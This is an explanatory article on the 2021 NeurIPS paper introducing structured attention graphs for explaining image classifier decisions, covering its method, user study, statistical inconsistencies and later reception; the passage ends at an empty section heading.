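# Structured attention graphs: the 2021 paper "One Explanation Is Not Enough" and its reception

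## Saliency maps and the first signs of several explanations, before November 2020

A structured attention graph is a diagram that explains one decision of an image classifier, a program that assigns a photograph to a category such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". The diagram shows a few small parts of the photograph, each of which alone gives the classifier nearly the same confidence as the whole photograph. It also shows how that confidence changes when pieces of those parts are removed. Vivswan Shitole, Fuxin Li, Minsuk Kahng, Prasad Tadepalli and Alan Fern, computer scientists at Oregon State University, introduced the idea in a preprint in November 2020. They presented the finished work in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, under the title *One Explanation Is Not Enough*.

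Shitole, Li and colleagues (2021) wrote *Structured Attention Graphs for Understanding Deep Image Classifications* in response to the saliency map, the most familiar picture of what matters to a classifier. They argued that a single map gives an incomplete understanding of a decision, because many other maps often explain it equally well. This argument makes two claims, that several explanations exist and that this is common. The case for showing people a graph also requires that people who see only one explanation go wrong. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence. The first signs that several explanations exist came from an attempt to build a better saliency map.

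### What a saliency map shows

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks, such as VGG and ResNet-50, trained on large collections of labelled photographs like ImageNet. The network takes an image's pixels and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each category it was trained to recognise, and these numbers add up to 1. Each number is the classifier's confidence in that category, and the category with the highest confidence is its answer.

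A saliency map, also called an attention map or a heatmap, weights each region of an image by its importance to a network's answer. It is usually drawn as a layer of colour over the photograph. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a ResNet-50 network that detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The weight in the map for "cow" was on the one black sheep in the flock. The researchers suspected that the training photographs had contained few black sheep.

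*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes a saliency map from the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids that record where various visual features appear in the image. For each grid, it computes how strongly the score for the chosen category responds to small changes in the grid's values, and averages those responses into one weight. It then adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, which leaves a coarse heatmap, 7 by 7 cells for ResNet-50.

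I-GOS comes from Li's group. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) search for a mask that hides as little of the image as possible while lowering the network's confidence as much as possible. This mask serves as the saliency map. An ordinary search tends to get stuck in poor solutions, so they guide it with gradients averaged over a series of images that fade from a blurred version to the image with the current mask applied.

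### Masking, deletion and insertion

Masking means hiding part of an image before passing it to the classifier. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) considered masking with a constant colour, random noise or blur. The choice matters because a classifier learns from natural photographs, and a photograph with holes in it is no longer natural. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval region appears on an otherwise plain canvas, a classifier may label it a balloon. Fong and Vedaldi saw their own search, which I-GOS improves on, exploit such weaknesses, in one case by adding swirls along the rim of a cup.

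Blur avoids the sharp edges, but it can leave too much information in the image. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. Shitole and colleagues blacked out the hidden pixels in their experiments and treated blur as an alternative.

With masking one can test a saliency map. Earlier tests often compared maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, in which case a map that correctly marks the road loses points. They proposed two tests that need no human judgement:

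- In the deletion test, one removes pixels from the image step by step, beginning with those that have the highest weight, and plots the confidence. A good map makes the curve fall early, so a small area under the curve is better.
- In the insertion test, one starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Here the curve should rise early, and a large area is better.

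Qi and colleagues ran both tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50 at a resolution of 7 by 7, I-GOS did slightly better than Grad-CAM on both, scoring 0.161 against 0.168 on deletion and 0.663 against 0.652 on insertion. They also explain why deletion alone is a weak test. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, a mask that merely breaks each leg may lower the confidence without covering the parts the classifier uses to recognise the animal, but such a mask does badly on insertion.

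A map scores well on both tests if its top pixels are both needed and enough for the classification. Fong and Vedaldi had described the same pair as two games. The goal of the "deletion game" is to find the smallest region whose loss makes the classifier's confidence collapse, and the goal of the "preservation game" is to find the smallest region that keeps it high. They called the games symmetric, but the smallest region may differ between them.

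### The school bus

Li's group worked on these questions in the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to the team's retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), it chose to explain networks without human language because people and machines may not draw inferences in the same way. The team also learned to distrust users' liking for explanations, because in many of its studies simple heatmaps raised people's trust in a network while people's predictions of its output stayed the same or got worse.

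While developing I-GOS, the researchers noticed that for some images the deletion and insertion curves did not mirror each other. In a photograph of a school bus, for example, a small piece of the image was enough for a confident classification, yet removing that piece did not lower the confidence. The retrospective calls this a "hint" that several explanations might exist, and adds that it had been naive to assume a network needs one particular part of an image to classify it.

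If the confidence stays high without the small piece, the rest of the image is also sufficient. The rest must then contain a set of pixels that is sufficient but cannot shrink any further without losing that sufficiency, and this set shares no pixels with the first piece. So two separate explanations exist for that photograph and that way of masking. The observation doesn't establish the size of the second one, which might cover most of the bus. The researchers chose this single photograph as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

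The I-GOS paper and the 2021 paper acknowledge the same DARPA contract, and the 2021 paper also credits the US National Science Foundation. Li had worked on the reliability of networks before. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Fuxin Li*, lists a $121,642 grant from the Future of Life Institute for a project on predicting when a deep network will be wrong.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

To go from a hint to something one can search for, the group needed a definition of "enough". Shitole and colleagues lay a 7 by 7 grid over the image, which gives 49 squares, or patches, each covering about 2% of the area. Write x for the full image, c for the category the classifier assigns to it, and f(N) for the confidence in c when only the patches in the set N are visible. Then N is a minimal sufficient explanation if

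f(N) ≥ 0.9 × f(x), and f(n) < 0.9 × f(x) for every smaller set n within N.

The first condition makes the set sufficient and the second makes it minimal. A minimal sufficient explanation (usually abbreviated MSE, but unrelated to mean squared error) need not be the smallest one for an image. The same image can have one of three patches and another of nine, as long as neither contains a smaller sufficient set.

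The threshold is 90% of the classifier's confidence on the full image, so a set must reach 0.855 when that confidence is 0.95, but only 0.45 when it is 0.50. A set can therefore count as "sufficient" even if it gives a confidence below one half. The 90% figure is a choice, and a different one would change which sets count.

The term comes from Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. They studied software that plans a series of actions under uncertainty, for instance to advise students on courses or guide people with dementia through washing their hands. An explanation was sufficient if its statements proved that the recommended action was the best one, and minimal if it used as few statements as possible. In the course-advising test, where an explanation could have up to four statements, 134 of 182 explanations needed one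 and the other 48 needed two.

In their problem, the value of an action was a sum of separate terms, so the program could sort the terms by how much each contributed and add them from the largest down until the total beat every alternative. This required only one weight per term. An image classifier's output isn't guaranteed to be a sum of separate terms, so the single weight a saliency map gives each pixel may not be enough to explain it.

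Suppose, for example, that an image has four patches, A, B, C and D, and the classifier's confidence on the full image is 0.95, so the threshold is 0.855. The confidence is 0.90 with only A and B visible, and 0.88 with only C and D visible. Every other pair and every single patch falls below the threshold. The image then has two minimal sufficient explanations, and the classifier follows the rule "(A and B) or (C and D)". Any three patches include one of these two pairs, so they also pass, as long as the extra patch doesn't push the confidence below the threshold.

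A saliency map would give the four patches one weight each, a, b, c and d. The natural way to score a pair is to add its two weights. For A with B to score higher than A with C, b must be larger than c. But C with D must also score higher than B with D, which requires c to be larger than b. No choice of weights satisfies both. If the map gives all four patches equal weight, which would be reasonable given their roles, A with B gets the same score as A with C, although the first pair passes and the second fails. A list of single weights cannot record which patches work together.

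Shitole and colleagues make the same point in logical terms. They treat the classifier's behaviour on one image as a disjunction of conjunctions ("and" groups joined by "or"), where each group is a minimal sufficient explanation. This simplification assumes that revealing more of an image never lowers the classifier's confidence, which they say holds with a few exceptions. Qi and colleagues had met such exceptions in their insertion tests, where confidence sometimes fell because a newly revealed area contained features of another category.

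The example proves that a single map can be incomplete, but not that it misleads anyone. A person who sees all four patches marked, and takes the map as a rough guide to where the evidence lies, has learned something true. Only an experiment with people can show whether they also draw false conclusions from it, and the group later ran one with students.

### Forerunners

The idea of explaining a decision by a part of the input that suffices for it already existed. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explain a prediction with an if-then rule. The rule names features that, when present, keep the prediction the same in at least 95% of random variations of everything else. For example, if a film review contains the words "not" and "bad", their classifier rates it positive nearly regardless of the other words.

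For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some segments of the image and covered the rest with a different picture. A network still classified the result as "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when the parts of the dog seemed to be underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. When several rules qualify, their method tries to choose the one that applies most widely, so the user gets one rule for each prediction. Shitole and colleagues compare these rules to the top level of their graph, and consider the lower levels, where patches are removed, to be the graph's advantage.

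Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) came closer still in *What made you do this?*, which defines a "sufficient input subset" as a minimal set of features that keeps a model's output above a threshold when everything else is masked. The Oregon State group's definition is practically the same, except that its threshold is a share of the full confidence instead of a fixed number. Carter and Mueller's team also turned the school bus observation into an algorithm by looking for several such subsets per input. Their procedure masks features one by one, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least, and then builds a subset from the features that lasted longest. It hides that subset and repeats the process on the remaining features until they can no longer keep the output above the threshold.

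In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words, each of which was enough for a model to predict a good rating for aroma. They also worked out that their procedure finds one subset for each alternative in a simple "or" function, but merges everything into a single subset for "and". The idea that one decision can have several sufficient grounds was therefore in print two years before the November 2020 preprint. The 2021 paper cites Khan and colleagues and *Anchors*, but not Carter and colleagues.

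Carter and colleagues require that the subsets share no features, whereas minimal sufficient explanations can overlap. Suppose the passing pairs in the invented example were instead A with B and A with C. Once their procedure had found and hidden A and B, only C and D would remain. Those fail, so it would report one subset. Both pairs would meet the definition of a minimal sufficient explanation.

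Carter and colleagues first tested their method on reviews, DNA sequences and handwritten digits, not ordinary photographs. In March 2020 *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) extended it to networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The CIFAR-10 networks stayed confident with 95% of the image masked, even though people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, pixels from the border of the image could suffice. Part of an image can therefore meet every condition for a sufficient explanation and still make no sense to people.

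## The November 2020 preprint: the graph and the user study

A classifier may have several sufficient grounds for one answer. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) observed that showing many separate explanations can overwhelm viewers, who also cannot easily see what the explanations have in common. They proposed the structured attention graph to address this and tested it on students against the single maps of Grad-CAM and I-GOS.

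### Building a graph

A program first collects candidates by searching for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches that reach the 90% threshold but would fall below it if any patch were removed. It uses beam search, which grows the sets one patch at a time. The 49 patches form about 563 trillion possible sets, so the program can try only a tiny share. Shitole and colleagues note that no method could recover every rule of the "(A and B) or (C and D)" kind from a manageable number of yes-or-no tests, even if revealing more patches never lowered the confidence. A graph may therefore omit some of an image's explanations.

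Many of the candidates are near copies of each other, so the program keeps only three, choosing them to overlap as little as possible. For a group X of explanations, the measure of overlap is

ψ(X) = the largest value of |Nᵢ ∩ Nⱼ| for any two different explanations Nᵢ and Nⱼ in X,

where |Nᵢ ∩ Nⱼ| is the number of patches that the two share. The aim is to find the three explanations with the lowest ψ. The program does not compare every possible trio. It takes a greedy route, adding one explanation at a time and always choosing the candidate whose largest overlap with those already chosen is smallest.

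Suppose the candidates are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {7, 8}, where the numbers stand for patches, and the program begins with {1, 2, 3}. It first adds {7, 8}, which shares no patches with {1, 2, 3}. It then adds {3, 5, 6}, which shares one patch with {1, 2, 3}, while {1, 2, 4} shares two. This makes ψ 1. Starting from {1, 2, 4} would have been better, because that set, {7, 8} and {3, 5, 6} have no patches in common. The greedy method can miss the best three sets, but there is a mathematical limit to how far it can fall short.

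The group also considered choosing three explanations that represent the whole pool well, but decided against it. If the pool consists of near copies, three of them can represent it well but give the viewer little information.

The number three is a compromise between variety and clutter, not a finding about the image. The program picks the three candidates that overlap least, but they may still overlap heavily, and need not be diverse in the sense of sharing at most one patch. So a graph with three explanations at the top is not evidence that the classifier had three separate grounds for its answer.

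Next, the program builds the lower levels. It removes one patch from an explanation, masks everything outside the remaining patches, and runs the classifier on the result to get a confidence. It does this for each patch in turn, so an explanation of five patches gets five "children", and then repeats the process on each child. It does not expand any node whose confidence is below 40%. Without a cut-off, an explanation of five patches would have 30 smaller sets below it, and one of ten patches would have 1,022. In the drawing, lines connect each node to its children and a red outline marks the removed patch. A node can have more than one parent, because removing patch A and then B leaves the same set as removing B and then A.

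Removing any patch from an explanation at the top of the graph pushes the confidence below the threshold, so the viewer judges how much the patch mattered by the size of the fall. If the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.84, the patch hardly mattered, whereas a fall to 0.10 means the other patches were of little use without it. The same patch may matter a great deal in one explanation and very little in another.

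In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs with a single GPU, making a graph took an average of 20 seconds with the narrowest beam search and 38 seconds with the widest. Grad-CAM took less than 4 seconds and I-GOS a little over 5.

### The shopping cart on the shore

One of the published graphs explains why the VGG network misclassified a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart". Shitole and colleagues attributed the mistake to a fence on the shore that looks like a cart. The network's confidence in "shopping cart" was over 83% when the fence and its reflection were both visible and 52% when only the fence was. The reflection was not enough on its own.

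A saliency map could mark both the fence and the reflection and give the fence more weight. It could not show that the reflection is weak evidence alone but adds about 30 percentage points of confidence when the fence is also visible. The graph gives the confidence for each combination of patches, but it does not show that the fence resembles a cart, which is the researchers' interpretation.

The group published graphs for three more errors, in which the network classified a recreational vehicle as a golf cart, a library as a prison and a racing car as a space shuttle. The group suggested that such graphs could help people debug a classifier, but these three are illustrations, and the study with students tested a skill other than debugging.

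### Sixty students and ten photographs

Shitole and colleagues wanted an explanation to give people a mental model of the classifier good enough to predict what it will do in new cases, so they asked people to make predictions. The participants were 60 engineering students at Oregon State University, 37 men and 23 women aged 18 to 30, who received $10 each. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which saw Grad-CAM maps, I-GOS maps or structured attention graphs.

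After a tutorial on image classification and saliency maps, each student worked through ten ImageNet photographs. Students saw each photograph with the classifier's answer and two versions of the photograph with different parts masked. They chose the version they thought the classifier would be more likely to put in the same category as the original, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then answered the same question again with an explanation on the screen.

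The researchers asked for a comparison because people are not good at predicting exact numbers. The graph contained neither of the two masked versions, so students could not look up the answer, but they could click on a version to highlight the nodes that shared patches with it.

Before the students saw any explanation, their scores were close to the 5 out of 10 expected from guessing. Afterwards, the students with the graph averaged 8.6 (standard deviation 1.698), compared with 5.4 for those with I-GOS (1.188) and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM (1.031). The graph's lead over either map is more than two standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Mann-Whitney U tests, which compare ranks and do not assume a bell-shaped distribution, gave p < 0.0001 for both comparisons. If the type of explanation made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 studies.

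Students with the graph also rated themselves surer of their answers when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with a map were about equally sure either way. Shitole and colleagues took this as a sign that students with the graph knew when to trust their mental model. This second result rests on less data than the first, because at 1.4 errors per person, a group of 20 makes only about 28 errors.

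Students also took 70% longer to read the graph than the maps, according to the researchers' September 2021 retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*. The maps had not slowed them down. Extra effort alone probably doesn't explain the scores, since students who spent longer on the questions did not necessarily do better.

### Taking the graph apart

Unlike the maps, the graph showed more than one explanation, showed what happened when patches were missing, and responded to clicks. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers recruited 40 more students, 30 men and 10 women, and split them into two groups. One group had the full graph without the highlighting. The other had the highlighting but only the top level of the graph, which showed a few sufficient explanations.

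Both groups scored significantly lower than the students with the complete version (p < 0.0001 for both). Students with the graph without highlighting still scored higher than those with Grad-CAM (p = 0.0004) or I-GOS (p = 0.0012). Students took longer to read the graph when they could not click, and less time when they had only the top level. In both groups, students were again more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

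The students who saw only the graph's top level matter most for the argument that one explanation is not enough. They saw several explanations where the map groups saw one, but without the graph's lower levels. Shitole and colleagues report that these students did worse than those who saw the whole graph, but give no test of their scores against those of the map groups. That test would have come closest to comparing several explanations with one. They did show that students did better with several explanations and the lower levels together than with a single map.

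In the retrospective, the researchers report that highlighting raised accuracy from 66% to 86% and cut response times by 30%. If 66% is the score for the graph without highlighting, students scored 12 or 13 percentage points higher with the graph alone than with the maps, and highlighting added another 20. More than half of the advantage over the maps would then come from the highlighting, which helped students find the relevant part of the graph.

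### The version that failed

The researchers also reported in the retrospective that an earlier version of the graph had failed. Students who used it spent 140% more time than they did without an explanation, and their performance did not improve. The researchers found that much of the time went into matching the patches in the question with those in the graph, so they added the highlighting. Shitole and colleagues do not mention the failed version in the preprint.

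This is hard to reconcile with the ablation, in which a graph without highlighting beat both maps. If the graph can help people on its own, it is unclear why the first version did not.

The two results may be compatible, because the comparisons were different. The failed version was compared with no explanation and brought no improvement. The ablation compared the graph with the maps, and students with maps scored slightly below 57%, the researchers' figure for average accuracy without an explanation. A score of 66% is 9 points above that average but 12 or 13 above the maps, so an advantage was easier to find in the ablation. An advantage of this size could also appear in one small study and not in another, or the first version may have had other faults. The researchers do not describe that version's layout or say how many people tried it, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

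The main result stands despite the failure. Revising a design until it works gives researchers more than one chance at a lucky outcome, but a p-value below 0.0001 would remain significant after correction for many attempts. The failure does suggest that another program that draws the same nodes and numbers may be of little use without a good way to navigate them.

### What the design favoured

In the preprint, Shitole and colleagues say that they sampled the ten photographs from ten ImageNet categories. In the retrospective, they add that the task concerned images with several explanations. Such images are a sensible test of the graph, since showing three explanations is of little use when an image has only one, but the 8.6 and the 5.3 are therefore not estimates for ImageNet as a whole. The researchers rightly limit their conclusion to images with several explanations, for which they say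 that showing all of them helps. This still slightly overstates the result, because the graph shows at most three.

The questions also suited the graph. Students had to decide which of two sets of patches would give the higher confidence, and the graph shows sets of patches with their confidences. Students with a map had to work this out from its colours. The masked versions in the questions were new, so students with the graph had to do some reasoning, but finding the most similar node and reading its confidence would have helped them a lot. Their high scores may therefore reflect their use of the graph as a reference table as much as their understanding of the classifier. The researchers could have separated the two by removing the explanation before asking the question, or by asking about a different photograph of the same kind of object.

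Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) did ask about different photographs in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. In their online study, saliency maps helped people learn some of the features that a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. So the question format was probably not the only reason the maps did poorly at Oregon State. Whether the graph would do better on new images is unknown, because Shitole and colleagues only asked about masked versions of the photograph that the graph explained.

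Only students with a form of the graph could click for highlights, so the highlighting might explain their advantage. The ablation answers most of this objection, because the graph also beat the maps when it had no highlighting. But it is weaker evidence than the main study, because the 40 extra students joined later and the researchers had not randomly assigned them together with the first 60. The researchers also didn't test the reverse by giving the map groups a tool of their own, such as one that adds up the weights of the visible patches.

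Finally, the sample was small, with about 20 young engineering students per group, all from one university. The study also used only ten photographs, and the p-values concern differences between students, not between photographs, so adding more students would not show that the result holds for other photographs. In the retrospective, the researchers acknowledge the general problem that people's limited attention spans keep studies short, and that a small selection of images invites the suspicion of cherry-picking. They would like to see series of ever larger studies, as in drug trials, and complain that computer science journals and conferences give little reward for testing existing methods, especially when the tests fail.

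### Whether the single maps misled anyone

A map can fail to help people without misleading them. Evidence that it misled them would be lower scores with the map than without it. The researchers made that comparison, and in the retrospective they report that both maps lowered scores, but not significantly. If the map groups started near the 57% average, they lost three or four percentage points, or less than half a question out of ten. The researchers suggest that the maps "might" have misled students into concentrating on one explanation, but the difference is so small that there may be no effect to explain.

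The spread of the scores offers a faint hint in their favour. People who toss a coin for ten questions get 5 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The standard deviations in the map groups were lower, at 1.2 and 1.0, which suggests that students tended to agree with each other, and to be right together on some questions and wrong together on others. A map that draws everyone's attention to the same spot could have this effect, but so could the photograph, if some parts look more important to people than they are to the classifier. Each student's answers to each question, before and after seeing the map, would help distinguish between these causes, but the preprint contains only total scores.

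There is a better case that the maps gave students no warning of their errors, since the students were about equally sure of right and wrong answers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) reported a similar result in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They showed saliency maps to 50 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked which of two concepts mattered more to a network. The participants were right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, and were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right. The researchers concluded that saliency maps may be misleading. The Oregon State study also suggests that maps may mislead in the sense of not warning people of their errors, though its students may have been just as poor at judging their answers before they saw a map.

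The study is therefore good evidence that a graph with highlighting helps people predict how masking affects images with several explanations, and that a single map does not. It is not evidence that people who see a single map understand less than people who see none.

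## The 2021 NeurIPS paper: counting explanations across ImageNet

The students worked with images that have several explanations, so the graph's practical value depends partly on how common such images are. The first version of the preprint, *Structured Attention Graphs for Understanding Deep Image Classifications* (November 2020), was mainly about the graph and gave examples of such images but no count. For NeurIPS, Shitole and colleagues changed the title to *One Explanation Is Not Enough* and put a systematic count on ImageNet ahead of the graph.

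The beam search that now supplies the graph's explanations was also new. The first version took the 20 patches that a saliency map ranked highest and tried every set of up to three, 1,350 sets in all. Three patches cover about 6% of a photograph, so that search missed any explanation that needed more. To measure the size of explanations, the researchers needed a search that could reach larger sets.

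### How beam search works

There are about 8.2 billion ways to choose 10 of the 49 patches, too many to try for even one photograph. Beam search tries a small selection of them:

1. The program starts from the patches that a saliency map ranks highest, treating each as a set of one.
2. It tries 15 additions to each set and runs the classifier on every result.
3. It keeps the sets with the highest confidence and drops the rest. The number it keeps is the width of the beam, which ranged from 3 to 15.
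4. It repeats the last two steps until sets reach the 90% threshold.

At width 15, each step takes at most 15 × 15 = 225 classifier calls. Going from one patch to ten takes nine steps, or at most about 2,000 calls.

A narrow beam can miss a passing set by discarding the smaller set it would have grown from. In the invented image from earlier, A with B passes, C with D passes, and every other pair fails. A beam of width 1 that starts from C finds C with D but never tries A with B. A beam of width 2 that starts from C and A finds both pairs.

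Beam search accounts for most of the time needed to make a graph, an average of 11 seconds at width 3 and 28 seconds at width 15. The time varied a great deal between photographs, with a standard deviation of 25 seconds at width 15. The older method it replaced, which tries every combination of a few patches, took just under 10 seconds. Beam search is slower but can find explanations that the older method cannot.

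### How small an explanation can be

For about 80% of the images, beam search found an explanation of at most 10 patches, a fifth of the image's area. Grad-CAM and I-GOS found one that small for only about 50%. A saliency map ranks the patches once, so the only set of ten it offers is the top ten. Beam search tries many sets and keeps the ones the classifier responds to best.

Beam search was likely to have some advantage, since it looks directly for what the test measures. Still, each set it finds proves that a set of that size is enough, so a better search could raise the 80% but not lower it. The other 20% of images may need more than ten patches, or the program may have missed an explanation with ten or fewer.

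In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the group takes this result as proof that the "locality assumption" holds for most images, meaning that a network can classify them without using the whole image. The result supports this, but "local" here means small in area. Ten patches scattered over a photograph would count just as much as one compact block around a bird's head. A set of patches that is enough on its own also need not be what the network relied on when it had the whole photograph. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) makes the related point that this notion of explanation is very different from a causal one.

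All these figures are for VGGNet. The researchers repeated the search on ResNet-50, where it was slightly worse at finding small explanations.

### How many explanations an image has

An explanation that uses ten of an image's 49 patches leaves 39, which may or may not contain a second explanation. To find out, Shitole and colleagues counted diverse explanations under two rules, one allowing no shared patches and the other allowing any two explanations to share one patch.

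| Network and beam width | Mean, no shared patches | Most common number | Mean, up to one shared patch | Most common number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, width 3 | 1.72 | 1 | 4.18 | 2 |
| VGGNet, width 15 | 1.87 | 2 | 4.51 | 3 |
| ResNet-50, width 3 | 1.66 | 1 | 3.27 | 1 |
| ResNet-50, width 15 | 1.73 | 1 | 3.41 | 1 |

The number of explanations depends heavily on how many patches they may share. Suppose a classifier can recognise a goldfinch from its head together with any one of four other patches. This image has four explanations if they may share one patch, but only one if they may share none, because all four include the head. The larger averages under the looser rule therefore do not show that the network could do without any particular part of the image. The stricter rule is the better guide to that, and it gives fewer than two explanations per image on average.

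The researchers suspect that ResNet-50 has lower counts because a different saliency map guided its search, rather than because of how the network works. This is consistent with a later study from the same group, *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2024), which found nearly the same count for both networks, 6.93 per image for VGG19 and 6.76 for ResNet-50.

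### Two tables that disagree

Shitole and colleagues also report that 79% of images have exactly one explanation when no patches may be shared, and 59% when one patch may be shared. If these percentages describe the same counts as the averages for VGGNet, the two sets of figures cannot both be right.

If 79% of images have exactly one explanation, then one is the most common number, but the other table gives two at width 15. With one shared patch allowed, 59% of images have exactly one explanation, so one should again be the most common number, but the other table gives three.

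The averages conflict with the percentages too. If 79% of images have one explanation and the mean is 1.87, the other 21% must have an average of (1.87 − 0.79) / 0.21, or about 5.1 separate explanations each. That is possible on a grid of 49 patches, but the numbers would then be widely spread, and the paper reports a small spread. When a share p of the images has exactly one explanation and the mean is m, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) must be at least

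p / (1 − p) × (m − 1)².

For p = 0.79 and m = 1.87, this gives 2.85, but the reported variance is 1.01. With one shared patch allowed, the variance would have to be at least 17.7, but the reported figure is 7.22. The figures for beam width 3 fail the same test, so the beam width is not the cause. The percentages can't both have come from ResNet-50 either, because its figures at width 15 would be compatible with the 79% but not with the 59%.

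The same formula, applied in reverse to a mean of 1.87 and a variance of 1.01, shows that at most 57% of images can have just one explanation, so at least 43% have several with no patches in common. If one shared patch is allowed, at least 63% have several. Under the other table, these shares are at most 21% and 41%. Several explanations may therefore be the normal case on the first reading, but on the second they occur in a minority of images.

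The group's retrospective gives the share of images with more than one explanation as "about 30%" when one shared patch is allowed, and as "more than 30%" in its summary. This is below the 41% that follows from the percentages, but closer to it than to the 63% that follows from the averages.

Another reason to be wary of the averages is that the search, as Shitole and colleagues describe it, returns at most as many explanations as the beam is wide. A beam of width 3 would therefore give at most three per image, yet the reported mean is 4.18. The program may have collected explanations over several steps. The one used by Jiang and colleagues must have done so, since it found nearly seven per image with a beam of width 5. A slip in a single table is unlikely, because the averages for VGGNet appear both in the main text and beside those for ResNet-50. The two tables may also be based on different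 counting rules. The lower figures seem more likely to be right, but confirming this would require the counts for each image.

The number of images is uncertain as well. The paper gives it as 50,000 and the retrospective as 5,000. Running time doesn't settle which is right, because both are feasible. At 28 seconds per image, the larger number would take about 16 days on one GPU and the smaller about 39 hours. The discrepancy matters little for the percentages. Even in a random sample of 5,000 images, the margin of error on a share of 30% is only slightly more than one percentage point, so chance cannot explain the gap between 30% and 41%, let alone between 30% and 63%.

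### What the counts depend on

The number of explanations of an image depends on several choices, including the threshold, so even a consistent table would not give a single number. In the invented image, the classifier's confidence is 0.95 on the full image and 0.88 on C and D together. The 0.88 is enough at a threshold of 90%, which requires 0.855, but not at 94%, which requires 0.893. Raising the threshold from 90% to 94% would therefore reduce the count from two separate explanations to one, with the same classifier.

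Lowering the threshold can increase the number of separate explanations for an image but cannot reduce it. Any set of patches that passes at 90% also passes at 80%, so it contains a minimal set for the lower threshold. If two sets share no patches, neither do the minimal sets inside them.

A finer grid has much the same effect. Cutting every patch into four keeps all the old sets available and may add smaller ones inside them. The 7 by 7 grid may therefore hide some separate explanations. But a finer grid also makes it easier to find masks that exploit a weakness of the network, so some of the additional explanations would be artefacts. The group prefers coarse masks partly for this reason.

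The method of hiding patches also affects how many patches an explanation needs. Shitole and colleagues blacked patches out for the main count and compared the sizes of the explanations with those from blurring. If the sharp edges of black patches lower the network's confidence, a set needs more patches to count as sufficient. If blurring leaves traces of the object, a set may need fewer. In their work on saliency maps, the researchers therefore check that the network's confidence is close to zero when the whole image is blurred. Without that check, some of the evidence for a "sufficient" set may come from the part of the image that is meant to be hidden.

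The search can miss explanations. The retrospective describes it as locating "most" of them, and this seems to be supported by the VGGNet averages, which rose by only 8 or 9% when the beam was made five times as wide. But a saliency map guides the search at every width, so all the searches may overlook the same areas. In the first version of the preprint, the researchers showed a goldfinch with three regions that neither Grad-CAM nor I-GOS marked as important, although each was enough for a confident classification.

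Stopping as soon as a set of patches reaches the threshold does not guarantee that the set is minimal. Suppose the program starts with patch A, adds B, and reaches the threshold after adding C. A and B together were not enough, but the program may never have tried B and C. If that pair reaches the threshold, A is unnecessary. To rule this out, the program would have to remove each patch in turn and run the classifier again. Even this check is conclusive only if revealing more of an image never lowers the classifier's confidence, which is not always true.

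Superfluous patches make explanations look larger than they are, but they do not inflate the stricter count, which allows no shared patches. Two sufficient sets with no patches in common each contain a different minimal set, so it is correct to count them as two. If the sets may share one patch, they can contain the same minimal set only when that patch is sufficient by itself.

The study by Jiang and colleagues shows roughly how much such choices matter together. They kept the grid and the threshold, but used blur, a beam width of 5 and the first 5,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, and they allowed explanations to overlap by more than one patch. They found an average of 6.93 explanations for VGG19, with 7.17 patches each, which is more than three times the count of separate explanations in the 2021 paper. Much of the increase probably comes from overlapping sets, so the average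 does not mean that VGG19 has seven independent ways of recognising the same object.

### What "often" can mean

Shitole and colleagues write in the NeurIPS paper's abstract that there are "often many other maps" that explain a classification equally well. "Often" is defensible if it means a substantial minority. By the paper's lower figures, roughly a fifth of the images have at least two explanations with no patches in common, and around 30 to 40% have several if explanations may share one patch. An incomplete search and a coarse grid would both make these figures too low, while artefacts of masking could make them too high. Only the disputed averages support the claim that most images have several explanations.

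"Many" is harder to defend. Even the table with the higher counts gives an average of less than one additional separate explanation per image. There may well be many other maps if they can overlap heavily, but a good part of them will then be variations on the same evidence. "Equally well" is also used generously, since a set counts if it reaches at least 90% of the full image's confidence.

The retrospective also concludes that a single heatmap is likely to mislead people or give them an incomplete explanation. The count supports the claim of incompleteness for images with several explanations, but it doesn't show whether people are misled, because counting patches can't establish what they infer from a heatmap.

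## Uses and criticisms by later researchers, 2022 to 2026

The 2021 paper drew a small, specialised response. The closest follow-ups came from Oregon State University, where members of the original team and their colleagues put the paper's search to new uses, and from King's College London, where a group that studies causality built a rival tool and published the most detailed criticism. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) also cites the paper.

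### Comparing networks

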